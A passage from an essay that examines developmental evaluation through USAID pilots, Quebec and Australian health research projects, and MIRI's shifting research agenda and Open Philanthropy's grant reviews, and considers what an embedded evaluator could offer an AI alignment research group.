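The researchers also had an interest in the result. They did not run the pilots, but they belonged to the consortium that did, and USAID paid for the research. They rated how well each pilot followed Patton's eight principles, then adjusted the ratings after each consortium partner and one of the evaluators had reviewed them. However, they also published much that reflects badly on the approach, including a whole report on a pilot that failed. A later evaluation, which USAID Learning Lab's *Developmental Evaluation Pilot*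 dates to mid-2020, supported the agency's digital strategy. DEPA-MERL found that the main barriers and enablers were consistent across its evaluations, but that study had no comparison group either.

### What the participants thought of it

Participants mostly liked developmental evaluation, and the hub's staff liked it most. The survey in DEPA-MERL's *A Study of the Sustained Uptake Developmental Evaluation* (2019) received 16 responses. Of the 15 people who compared the approach with traditional evaluation, 11 said it was much better because it took account of local complexities and gave timely feedback. All 12 people who were asked and answered whether they would recommend it to other organisations said they would.

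In Cambodia, 14 of the 26 people invited to take the survey responded, and ten of them would recommend the approach. Eight of the 12 who named its least valuable aspect chose the timing, even though the method is meant to provide quick feedback. Some had wanted the evaluation to start earlier, and others found it hard to get written feedback promptly.

USAID's staff rated developmental evaluation lower than the grantees did. On a scale where five meant much better than traditional evaluation, the three USAID respondents gave an average of 3.3, against 4.2 from everyone else. The gap was widest on cost-effectiveness, where the averages were 1.5 and 3.7. Three people are too few to prove much, but USAID was paying the whole bill, so the people who found the evaluation most useful were getting it free. Half of all the respondents said they didn't know whether it was cost-effective.

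### When the funder reads the findings first

USAID had to approve most of what the evaluator in Cambodia wrote before he could share it with the partners. Esper and colleagues judged that this pilot fell partly short on two of Patton's principles, co-creation and timely feedback, because USAID wanted to see findings first.

USAID was both the funder and one of the organisations under study. The evaluator worried about this early on, because he might have to report a problem to the official it concerned. Some members came to believe that he looked only into things that interested USAID. Organisations at the edge of the network had given him information and knew that he had made recommendations, but not what they were or who had seen them.

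As he reported negative findings, staff at the organisations he had criticised began to tell him less. One interviewee described their attitude as "you work with USAID". The Global Alliance had been copying him only on unimportant emails, which is understandable given what later happened to its award. Others thought he favoured Save the Children because he ate lunch with its staff.

Researchers would make the same calculation. If the foundation's programme officer reads about a failed debate experiment before the group has discussed it, the group will be more careful about what it says in front of the evaluator next time. The evaluator then loses access to the informal conversations they were placed inside the team to hear. Yet a funder who sees nothing can't learn from the evaluation, so the group and the funder need to agree in advance on what the funder will see and when.

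The hub had much less trouble. Its evaluator, Rebecca Herrington, met the teams every week and shared findings as close to real time as possible. Esper and colleagues judged that she had applied all eight principles. But the hub was the part of USAID that had commissioned the pilots, and its own evaluation office funded the work and helped guide it. Its teams did not depend on an outside funder to renew their grants. That probably made candour easier, and it makes the hub a poor guide to how a grant-funded research group would behave.

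Herrington also gave advice or helped put the change into practice for 15 of the 22 outcomes. The staff seem to have valued this, but by Patton's rule it meant she could not judge the changes independently.

### The pilot that never got going

The evaluation at the Bureau for Food Security produced almost nothing. *Key Lessons from an Attempted Developmental Evaluation Pilot* (Baylor, Fatehi and Esper, 2020) explains why, based on six interviews with the evaluator, Haneen Malallah, and three with people at the bureau.

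The bureau was about to become part of a new one in an agency-wide reorganisation that staff called the Transformation. Some senior leaders wanted an evaluator to help design knowledge management for the new bureau, and the timing looked ideal. The pilot began in December 2018, but the US government shut down on 22 December for 35 days.

Malallah could not get into the building for four and a half months, so she worked in a café, where it was hard to ask sensitive questions. Once inside, she spent a while without a computer or Wi-Fi. Later, the staff had to work from home because of renovations. Nobody had decided which team she would join, and people often forgot to include her in emails.

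A better-organised start would have fixed some of this, but the reorganisation was a more serious obstacle. People with authority over the evaluation kept leaving, and whoever took over their duties usually had more urgent things to do. Those who remained were unsure who could decide what. When Malallah asked questions, staff often didn't know the answer or weren't allowed to tell her. Evaluators often win people over with a quick, useful piece of work, so she mapped one team's stakeholders, but the people who had asked for the map then disagreed about who it was for.

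After nine months, the bureau and the consortium had not agreed on a scope of work or any evaluation questions. Esper and colleagues add that no decision maker was present who could have used any findings.

The two accounts differ on buy-in, although the same three researchers wrote both. In the 2021 paper, they say the pilot began with strong buy-in and then lost it. In the earlier report, a member of the bureau's staff describes the initial excitement as a "bubble" among a few people who had seen the approach work elsewhere and never managed to pass on their enthusiasm. Both could be true if the leaders were keen and the people who would have to work with the evaluator were not. A research group could easily repeat the mistake, because a director who admires developmental evaluation can hire an evaluator in a week, even though the researchers who have to talk to that person may not be keen.

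Baylor and colleagues recommend checking buy-in throughout an evaluation and being willing to stop. The evaluation can continue after losing one important supporter if the others remain committed. It may be best to end it if nobody replaces that person and the rest have lost interest, or if people still can't agree on a scope after several months. Baylor and colleagues suggest that this evaluation should perhaps have ended sooner.

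### How much can be in doubt?

Patton told the researchers, in a discussion of the failed pilot, that developmental evaluations "require a coherent organizational context to be effective", which Esper and colleagues explain as well-defined goals and a clear administrative structure. He said that situations like the bureau's "need organizational development, not DE".

This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the approach suits people facing volatile conditions and unknown outcomes. It could also become an excuse. If supporters credit the evaluation for every success and blame the context for every failure, no result can count against the evaluation. They can avoid this only by saying beforehand which contexts are coherent enough. DEPA-MERL tried to do this through its vetting, which the bureau passed.

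The question is pressing for an alignment group that has begun to doubt its whole purpose, because Patton's condition, taken literally, would exclude the group just when it most needs help. The pilots suggest a narrower reading. The Cambodian network lacked a clear administrative structure, since its members were confused about who was meant to do what. But it had a shared aim and a funder with the power to change the arrangement. In the bureau, by contrast, hardly anyone felt able to decide anything.

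By that standard, the debate group is coherent enough even if all eight researchers have lost faith in debate. They still want to make AI safer, and their research lead can drop the agenda. Suppose instead that the lead has resigned, three of the others want to join an AI company, and the rest disagree about whether technical research can help at all. An evaluator could describe that disagreement accurately but would have nobody to report it to. The group's board would first have to appoint someone to decide its future.

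The difficult case is in between, where the lead is still in charge but wonders whether the group should exist. Evidence could help the lead decide, provided they intend to. But an embedded evaluator might not be the best person to supply it, because they would lose their job too if the group closed.

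## Health research projects in Quebec and Australia

Two groups of health researchers have used developmental evaluation in settings closer to an alignment group's than the Minnesota programme or the USAID pilots, which were not trying to produce research findings. In Quebec, the evaluators tried it in two projects and gave it up in both. In Australia, a research network used it for years and carried it over into its successor.

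### Why the Quebec evaluators gave it up

Rey, Tremblay and Brousselle describe both Quebec projects in *Managing Tensions Between Evaluation and Research*. Lynda Rey evaluated a project at a university hospital in the Montreal area that wanted to promote health as well as treat illness, and was trying this out in its perinatal centre. Marie-Claude Tremblay evaluated a regional public health agency's project to train teams from health and social services centres to set up their own health-promotion work. Both projects were new and their leaders had asked for support, so developmental evaluation seemed a natural choice. Each evaluator joined the project team.

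Rey and Tremblay, who both held doctoral awards, also had their own research aims. They wanted to explain in general how projects like these become established, so that people elsewhere could use the findings. The project teams mostly wanted help with their own projects.

These aims needed different data. The hospital staff asked Rey for short literature reviews, patient-satisfaction questionnaires and monitoring of particular activities. These helped the staff but could not explain how a hospital's circumstances affect a project's chances. Tremblay's team wanted to know what was hindering the training so that they could fix it. Her theoretical analysis required other sources, such as team members' logbooks and a review written a year after the start. These did not always exist when the team wanted answers, so she had to run two separate data collections.

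Tremblay was also judging her own work, because she was helping to develop the programme she was evaluating. Her analysis was supposed to explain what had influenced the project, including her own feedback. Being a researcher also made it harder for her to win the team's confidence. Rey, by contrast, had few chances to influence decisions at the hospital, because the staff saw her as the researcher and hired an outside consultant to help them develop their activities.

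Finally, careful analysis took longer than the teams could wait. Rey spent a year settling in at the hospital and building trust, mainly by answering immediate requests, and collected none of her planned research data in that time. Her questionnaires and interviews began in the summer of 2011, nearly a year and a half after the evaluation started. Rey and colleagues point out that research results often describe a version of a project that the staff have since changed.

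They say that their feedback in the two cases led to useful adjustments, though they don't describe any, and they still recommend the approach for planning and for developing organisations. They suggest that researchers who want to do both jobs could learn from action research, which aims to change a situation and produce general knowledge about it at the same time.

Rey and Tremblay were researchers evaluating health projects. The debate group would itself be a research project, and its evaluator would not have to publish a theory of how research groups change their minds, so the conflict over data would largely disappear. It could easily return if a foundation tried to save money by using a doctoral student who wants to study the group as the evaluator. The judge-and-judged problem would remain either way.

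The conflict about time would also remain, but the people being evaluated would now be the ones who needed more time. If a proper experiment takes four months and the evaluator wants something to discuss every fortnight, the researchers may drift towards small experiments that finish sooner. Rey's first year at the hospital shows how easily quick requests can crowd out slow work, even when everybody means well.

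### An Australian network with its own evaluator

The Centre for Research Excellence in Integrated Quality Improvement was a network of researchers, health services and policy bodies. It ran from November 2014 to November 2019, funded by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, and aimed to improve primary healthcare for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Its members worked on continuous quality improvement, in which a clinic measures the care it gives, changes something, and measures again.

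Evaluation was one of the network's five research aims from the start, and it had its own budget. According to *Using developmental evaluation to enhance continuous reflection, learning and adaptation* (Bailie, Laycock and colleagues, 2020), the project manager was originally going to do the evaluation while also setting up the network's agreements and procedures. In late 2016 the management committee changed the job to put evaluation first. Jodie Bailie took it on in January 2017, more than two years into a five-year grant, and kept some of the project management duties.

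Much of her evidence came from records that the network kept anyway, such as minutes, attendance lists, publication lists and feedback forms from meetings. She and her colleagues also carried out two large reviews, in the second and fourth years. For the fourth-year review they interviewed 28 people, then did 36 more interviews to follow up on the issues it raised. Members discussed the findings by asking what had happened, what it meant and what they should do next. The evaluators recorded the resulting decisions in logs and minutes.

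From mid-2017 the evaluators held a conference call every fortnight and met in person every six months. Bailie sat on the management committee, so the network's leaders could hear about a problem soon after she did. The wider membership met only twice a year. For example, members completed a survey in January 2018 and discussed the results at a workshop in May. That gap was long by Patton's two-week standard, but probably short enough for the decisions at hand, because the network could redesign its meetings at most twice a year.

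### What the network changed

Bailie and colleagues list more than a dozen findings and what the network did about each. The table below gives four of them. The counts in the right-hand column are from a later paper by Bailie, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), *Methodological pluralism for better evaluations of complex interventions*.

| Finding | What the network did | What it later counted |
|---|---|---|
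| Members wanted training | Ran online seminars and masterclasses on topics that members suggested, such as social media and working with policymakers | 16 masterclasses; 166 people attended at least one |
| The network needed a stronger part in policymaking | Paid for time to write policy and parliamentary submissions, invited policymakers to meetings, and briefed them on results | 7 submissions |
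| More Indigenous people needed to attend and lead | Telephoned invitations instead of emailing them, set aside money for attendance, added an Indigenous researcher to the leadership, and required Indigenous leaders or co-leaders on new projects | Indigenous people and organisations went from 27% to 44% of participation at the twice-yearly meetings |
| The newsletter needed more readers | Added pictures and members' articles, and sent it on Tuesdays or Thursdays at 10 am or 2 pm | 26 issues, with an average of 70 opens each |

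Readers can follow each change from a finding to an action, which they can't do in Patton's account of the Minnesota programme. But most of the counts measure activity, such as parliamentary submissions, rather than its effects. Neither paper names a policy that changed because of a submission.

The rise in Indigenous participation is itself a result, because the network's members had agreed that Indigenous people should lead and direct its research on Indigenous people's health. The members could report progress on this aim without waiting for anyone's health to improve.

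Nearly all the changes concerned how the network ran and who led it. Members did refine their research priorities in a series of workshops, and they applied for funding for a successor with an Indigenous chief investigator and a leadership team that was half Indigenous. None of the listed changes was a decision to abandon a line of research, so the Australian case, like the others, provides no evidence about the decision that matters most to an alignment group.

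### What the evaluators found difficult

Bailie was both evaluator and project manager, and she and her co-authors admit that the two jobs were often hard to separate. They also worried about whether they were doing developmental evaluation at all, because they had found little published guidance on its methods. Bailie had an experienced practitioner as a mentor and a working group of other evaluators to discuss such questions with. A lone evaluator inside a group of eight researchers would not have a mentor or a working group unless the funder arranged them.

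An embedded evaluator can easily come to see the work too favourably. To guard against this, Bailie and colleagues had two researchers collect the data, compared several kinds of source, and brought people who were not active in the network into the analysis. They also warn that flexibility can lead evaluators to pursue interesting but less important questions.

Members had limited patience, since many were busy health workers and some split their time between patients and research. The evaluators therefore used existing records where they could and collected data once for several purposes. In the debate group, an evaluator could likewise read the experiment plans and meeting notes before asking anyone for an hour of their time.

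The most searching criticism came after the network's funding had ended. In *Reflecting on the quality of a methodologically pluralist evaluation*, Bailie, Matthews and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evaluation using 14 questions for judging research from an Indigenous perspective. Three of the six authors were Indigenous, and the Indigenous and non-Indigenous authors first worked separately so that everyone could speak freely. The two groups disagreed on the basic question of who could provide the community's voice. The non-Indigenous authors thought that representatives of Indigenous organisations had helped provide it, while the Indigenous authors held that only Indigenous people could.

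The six concluded that the evaluation had not fully met any of the 14 standards. The methods were all Western, university rules had left Indigenous participants little control over the data, and nobody had hired Indigenous staff specifically for the evaluation. One Indigenous author recalled "the weight of being the lone voice" in the network's leadership. All six had belonged to the network and acknowledge that this gave them an interest in presenting the evaluation favorably, which makes their criticisms more believable.

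Having people answer separately and then compare their answers takes little effort and would suit a research group. The debate group's junior members and leaders could each write down whether they thought the agenda was working before seeing anyone else's answer. That would avoid the problem at the Cambodian workshop, where junior staff had to vote in front of their bosses.

### Why they added other methods

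The developmental evaluation helped members decide what to change next. It was less useful for explaining why the network worked, how it had grown, or what it had achieved. The evaluators had planned from the start to survey members' working relationships and to assess the impact and cost of some projects. They added three methods as new questions came up.

In a principles-focused evaluation, evaluators examine whether people follow their stated principles and what happens when they do. The network's members had said that shared principles, such as Indigenous leadership of research, were important to them, so the evaluators interviewed 35 people about how the network put those principles into practice. After hearing the early findings, members agreed to use the principles as criteria for awarding seed funding.

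A framework analysis sorted interviews and documents under predefined headings such as communication and time. It suggested that the network owed much to the trust its members had built over more than 15 years of working together. A new network can't acquire that trust by copying this one's procedures.

The evaluators also analysed who had written papers with whom between 2002 and 2019. They found that publication sped up after the network took its new form, and that organisations had become connected to each other instead of depending on one at the centre. Women and Indigenous researchers were still under-represented among the authors. Because the publications were public, the analysis took almost none of the members' time.

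The membership surveys were the most revealing because they included an unflattering result. Cunningham, Potts and colleagues (2022), in *Network evaluation of an innovation platform in continuous quality improvement*, asked members to rate the network and to name the people they shared information and collaborated with. Between 2017 and 2019 the ratings held steady, but the average respondent was sharing information and collaborating with fewer members, a decline that the ratings alone would not have shown.

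The fall may be partly an artefact of the survey method. The response rate dropped from 80% to 65%, and the second survey extended to people whom other members had nominated. In the first survey, the researchers had filled in non-respondents' links from other members' answers, but they could not do this for the nominated people who did not reply to the second. They also found new collaborations in both years.

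These methods gave a fuller picture, but they were not independent checks on each other, because members of the network ran them, often using the same documents. The survey paper's eight authors all completed surveys, so they may have made up as much as a sixth of the roughly 50 respondents. Cunningham and colleagues argue that objective network measures reduced the risk of bias, which is fair for the links between members but not for the ratings.

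### Was it worth the money?

None of these methods could show whether the network was worth its cost. The evaluators studied value for money in only a few of the network's projects, as the later book chapter *Learning from two decades of CQI research in Indigenous PHC* confirms.

In one of these projects, Lessons from the Best to Better the Rest, researchers studied six health centres whose care had improved consistently and hoped to pass on what they learned to struggling centres. Ramanathan, Larkins and colleagues (2021) estimated in *What was the impact of a participatory research project* that the project cost a little over A$900,000, including the time given by researchers, health staff and patients.

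They had hoped to calculate a return on investment but could not, because they had no comparison to show what would have happened without the project, many of the benefits had not yet appeared, and others were hard to express in dollars. Instead, they listed the costs and consequences side by side and left readers to judge. The two most important consequences, better care at the struggling centres and better health in their communities, were listed as "not yet available".

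The only consequences with a dollar value were further research grants, worth between A$1.41 million and A$1.66 million. Most of this was an A$1.16 million grant for a follow-up project, and the rest was a share of the funding for the network's successor. Two of the project's own researchers estimated that share at 10% to 20%.

The National Health and Medical Research Council paid for both the original project and the follow-up, so these figures don't represent a profit. The main measured result of the council's funding was that it provided more funding. Winning a competitive grant is some evidence that reviewers thought the work promising, but not that patients were better off. The same applies to the A$32 million in collaborative research grants that the network lists among its achievements.

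Interviews with staff at three of the six centres provided some of the missing information. One clinician said that the benefits had become part of how the organisation delivered its services. A manager was delighted that the A$10,000 each centre received as compensation had bought emergency equipment and instruments for examining skin. These purchases helped patients, but a donor could have funded them without doing any research.

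There is also no figure for whether the evaluation was worth paying for. Bailie and colleagues call the spending on it "reasonably small compared to the overall project budget" but do not give the amount. In their 2024 paper, they write that the evaluation played a crucial role in getting the network funded again. This suggests that the funder found the evidence useful, and also means that the network's own evaluators supplied part of the case for its next grant. The network's successor ran from 2020 to 2025 and kept the approach. Its evaluators' preliminary finding was that it had achieved its goals.

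### Fast and slow answers in alignment research

The Australian case suggests that an evaluator can give researchers prompt and useful feedback on how they work together and where they are heading. In the debate group, an evaluator would need a few weeks to find out whether the engineers and the theorists expect the same thing from the next experiment, whether the lead has heard the junior members' doubts, and whether anyone at an AI company has time to try the method. The group could act on the answers at its next planning meeting.

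It takes longer to find out whether a technical result is correct and how much it matters. Suppose the group's first experiment shows no benefit from debate. Other specialists may need to check whether the judges understood the task, whether the AI models argued well enough for the test to be fair, and whether a second team gets the same result. A positive result would need at least as much checking, then a trial on a system that a developer uses. An evaluator who understands organisations but not machine learning can't do this work or speed it up, and could do harm by reporting in week six that debate "isn't working" after seeing only one poor set of results and a meeting where the team was discouraged.

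For claims that an experiment can test, the gap between feedback and results is smaller for alignment researchers than for the Australians. A clinic may have to wait years to see whether its patients are healthier, while the debate group can rerun an experiment on a new model within months. For the claim that debate will keep future AI systems safe, the gap is at least as wide as in health research.

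Some of the Australian network's measures of success do not transfer to alignment research. Wider participation was one of the network's purposes, so attendance figures could measure its progress. An alignment group that runs more seminars, gains co-authors and wins another grant may be no closer to making AI safer. An evaluator under pressure to report quickly will be tempted to use these measures because they are easy to count every month.

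Ramanathan and colleagues recommend planning an impact assessment before the research begins and, where it helps, assessing a chain of linked projects together. They found it hard to separate one project's results from those of the work that led to it and followed it. The same difficulty would arise with a group that moved from debate to sabotage monitoring and brought along its software and its experience of running experiments. But a programme officer usually has to decide on renewal at the end of a two-year grant, when the second project has barely begun. To find out by then whether the debate results are sound, the officer will have to ask specialists who had no part in them, some of whom may reasonably say it is too early to tell.

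## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: changes of agenda partly out of public view

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asked specialists for this kind of judgment in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The specialists disagreed, but they at least had papers to read. In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research and kept most of the results private. In 2020 its director wrote that this research had largely failed.

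MIRI had already made more basic changes to its agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. For most of the next decade it concentrated on writing, conferences and building a community of people who took the problem seriously. It moved to full-time technical research in 2013.

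### A mathematical theory of agents

MIRI published its first research agenda, Agent Foundations, in 2014. Standard theories of rational choice put the agent outside the world it reasons about, like a player looking down at a chessboard. A real AI system is a small part of its world, has limited time to think, and may have to reason about its own code. MIRI's researchers thought nobody knew, even in principle, how such a system should reason, and tried to work it out mathematically.

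One of MIRI's research problems was how to be uncertain about mathematics. A sensible person would say that a digit of pi nobody has computed has a one in ten chance of being a 7, but under ordinary probability theory the chance has to be either zero or one, because the digit is already fixed. MIRI wanted a general method for giving answers like one in ten, including about what a computer program will do before anyone has run it.

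MIRI's theory of change was indirect. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explains that solving these problems would make researchers less confused, which he calls "deconfusion", so that future developers could see the alignment problem clearly. The solutions would not tell anyone how to build a safe system. He compares the situation to trying to land on the Moon before anyone has invented calculus.

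Deconfusion is hard to test for. Yudkowsky told Open Philanthropy before its review that the most useful ideas would probably look so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He regarded difficult-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still flailing around. If he was right, a reviewer who was unimpressed by the research could not tell from that whether it had failed or succeeded.

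### Outside experts read the papers

MIRI chose five of its best recent results for the review. Open Philanthropy sent the ones that had been written up to eight academics and to four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers and programme staff considered separate questions: whether the work was good mathematics, and whether it would make AI safer.

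Before the papers went out for review, the funder asked Soares to predict the verdicts. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) gives his forecasts. The table compares them with the academics' opinions, most of which come from Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

| Paper | What it was about | Soares's forecast: bad / "meh" / good | What the academics thought |
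|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-producing reflection | Software that can reason about programs that check proofs, which might one day let a program vet its own updates | 25% / 65% / 10% | The only reviewer was very positive, and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately |
| Inductive coherence | Giving unproved statements probabilities that respect the logical links between them | 20% / 60% / 20% | One did not find the results particularly interesting, and the other was "not extremely impressed" |
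| Asymptotic convergence | Learning to predict computations whose results arrive after longer and longer delays | 35% / 57% / 8% | One could not confirm the proofs, and the other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two" |
| Optimal predictors | An unfinished draft on algorithms that give approximate answers | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed; the reviews are not public |

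Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would be lukewarm, but he gave the best-received paper only a 10% chance of a good review. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anybody called the convergence result incorrect. The reviewer who doubted it found several gaps in the main proof but suspected the authors could repair them. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

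The same reviewer asked why the authors had not tried a simpler standard method. Soares replied that the paper contained an example constructed to show that this method fails. The paper, the review and the reply are all public, so anyone with enough mathematics can check who was right.

The two academics also disagreed about how hard the convergence result was. The one who doubted the proofs thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly, much longer than the day or two estimated for a graduate student.

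Open Philanthropy's advisers differed more about relevance. One thought the reflection paper was about as promising for safety as other research they had seen proposed. Another called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising for safety than usual. They expected future AI systems to use rules of thumb rather than prove theorems. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

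Soares traced the disagreement to two assumptions, neither of which can be settled by checking a proof. He thought a system would be much harder to align without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of AI came first.

Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and instead gave $500,000 for one year. Its staff felt they could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the award to August 2016.

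Much of the case for the grant had little to do with the papers. The funder credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, thought it would bring more researchers into the field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. The funder also admitted that its technical assessment could be wrong, since Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

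It expected to renew the grant once, then reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two years. To keep funding MIRI then, it would probably need a clearer case for the old agenda, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### Why the second grant was larger

On 16 October 2017, before two years had passed, Open Philanthropy published its decision to give MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before.

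The main reason was a review by a machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes the researcher as outstanding and very positive about MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that both respects the logical links between them and learns from patterns. MIRI had found these difficult to combine. The funder was still sceptical overall because of its other advisers, but it now had a more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

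Logical induction had been the fifth result in the 2016 review. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. MIRI thought it was better than its earlier work, but Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain about that until it could thoroughly review a written version. Private review by two trusted people was therefore not enough to settle the matter. After MIRI made the work public, a third person's review helped to release millions of dollars. That reviewer was anonymous, but other experts could read the same paper and disagree.

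By the time the larger grant arrived, MIRI was changing direction. It had announced the machine learning agenda in May 2016, to study safety problems in systems developed from existing methods. During 2017 it cut back on this work, which it had found "less obviously tractable" than its other research, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). The researchers on the project had moved on to other things, on good terms. An outsider could see only that they had left, and MIRI doesn't say whether it lost interest in the agenda because they left or the other way round.

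MIRI had also begun the private research that would become its main focus. Open Philanthropy mentioned neither change in its published reasons for the 2017 grant. The grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on something new. A good result on one problem is some evidence that a group will do well on another, but the review of logical induction could not show whether the new research was sound.

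### Research behind closed doors

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), staff said they now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking, somewhat sooner than before. They cited the money and talent flowing into the field and the success of the Go program AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players without any major conceptual breakthrough. They planned to explore some new directions privately at least until late 2017, and to reassess in the autumn how much effort they deserved.

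Soares gave a fuller account in November 2018. The researchers were looking for new ways to build powerful AI that would be understandable from the start, as an alternative to modern machine learning, in which developers train a large network by repeatedly adjusting it. They were also looking for parts of thinking they could make transparent, and running experiments on some alignment problems. Much of this was programming, so MIRI could hire good engineers instead of searching for an unusual kind of mathematician, but the theory of change was still deconfusion.

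The two explanations are in tension. If AGI is coming sooner, it is more likely to resemble existing machine learning, as MIRI said in 2017, and there is less time to develop an alternative to machine learning. Soares's answer was that a system built on existing principles would be too opaque to align in practice. An evaluator would have wanted to know how MIRI expected to finish its alternative in time, and what it would do if it was late.

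From then on, MIRI would release a result only if it specifically decided to. Soares worried that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, and he did not want them spending time justifying half-formed ideas to a wide audience.

He expected the policy to reduce the scientific feedback MIRI got from outside and to make fundraising harder, because donors would find it harder to know whether its work was worth supporting. He added that MIRI had not adopted the policy earlier because of drawbacks like these, and that it now seemed workable partly because money was less tight. MIRI had raised $5.85 million in 2017 and spent just under $2.1 million, so it was less dependent on any one donor's judgment when its work became harder to judge.

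### Four years of progress reports

MIRI made numerical predictions about its public research. Each year Soares, and later his colleague Scott Garrabrant, forecast progress in several areas on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and they graded the results themselves. In March 2017 Soares predicted a 1 for work on how an agent can trust a successor it can't fully predict, and MIRI later gave that year's progress a 4.

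MIRI also drew attention to its own misses. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), which includes Garrabrant's forecasts, warns that MIRI had merged some categories, making its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they were. However, MIRI's 2016 forecast for its work on mathematical uncertainty appears as a 5 in two of its posts and as a 3 in a third. This is probably a copying error, but the later figure makes an accurate forecast look like unexpectedly good progress.

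The scores left out any research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon. Outsiders had only general descriptions of the new directions. In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the team expected the research "to die soon", and that some hoped it might eventually lead to progress on all the basic problems of alignment. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. It had hired eight more researchers over the previous two years.

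A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He said progress had been too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. He did not know whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others explored new ideas. MIRI continued its public mathematical work.

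It takes some courage to tell donors this, but outsiders could check hardly any of it beyond the departures and the spending, which was slightly over $7.4 million in 2020. The post reports no failed experiments or missed targets. It describes the abandoned approach in only a sentence or two, so other researchers could learn very little from the failure.

Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI throughout. Good Ventures, its partner foundation, lists a later grant of $2,652,500 over two years, and MIRI reported receiving $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020. The listing describes planned activities, such as alignment research and workshops, but does not assess the private research. A web search found no later public assessment of MIRI by the funder under its new name.

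### From research to a campaign

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it began to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and it announced the change in early 2024. It told newsletter readers that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

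The theory of change in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) is easier to follow. MIRI's stated aim is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI would explain the danger to the public and policymakers, who would then press for an international agreement, and the delay would give people time to find a safe way forward.

The evidence MIRI cited was mostly public as well. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had attended a US Senate forum at which the majority leader asked everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI said it would not have predicted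 this much interest at the start of the year.

These events show that more people were listening, but not that MIRI was the right group to talk to them. In 2018 Soares had argued that plenty of others were doing outreach and that MIRI's comparative advantage was in research. One staff member, in a published dissent from the new strategy, likewise argued that MIRI could contribute more in the longer term through research that supports regulation.

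MIRI has followed the plan since then. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published an example international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. By mid-2026 MIRI had started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and its staff were giving interviews on Fox News and at a CNBC event, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). In October it updated a memo on China's willingness to negotiate about AI.

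A funder can read nearly all of this and can see that there is no agreement to halt frontier AI yet, but it would struggle to tell how much MIRI had done to bring one closer.

### Could an evaluator inside MIRI have told the funder?

Suppose Open Philanthropy had paid for an embedded evaluator at MIRI from 2017 to 2020, who had access to everything and had promised to keep the technical details secret.

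One reason to have a full-time evaluator is that they would have spent 100 hours at MIRI within three weeks. Dewey's 100 hours were generous for a grant investigation, but the funder was still not confident that it fully understood the research. Soares thought that the disagreement with the reviewers depended on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to convey, which is a good reason to want an evaluator who is there every day.

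An evaluator could also have passed on useful facts without revealing any ideas. In 2018 Soares wrote that many of his colleagues had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". The evaluator could have asked them to write down those feats, with dates, and a year later told the funder how many they had achieved, without saying what the feats were. The funder could also have learned whether the reassessment planned for the autumn of 2017 took place, and whether junior staff had doubts before the leaders did. Since MIRI was already disappointed with its concrete results in 2019, such a record might have warned the funder a year or more before the official admission.

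MIRI had shown secret work to outsiders before, when it presented logical induction to Dewey and Christiano. Its later policy explicitly allowed sharing results with selected groups.

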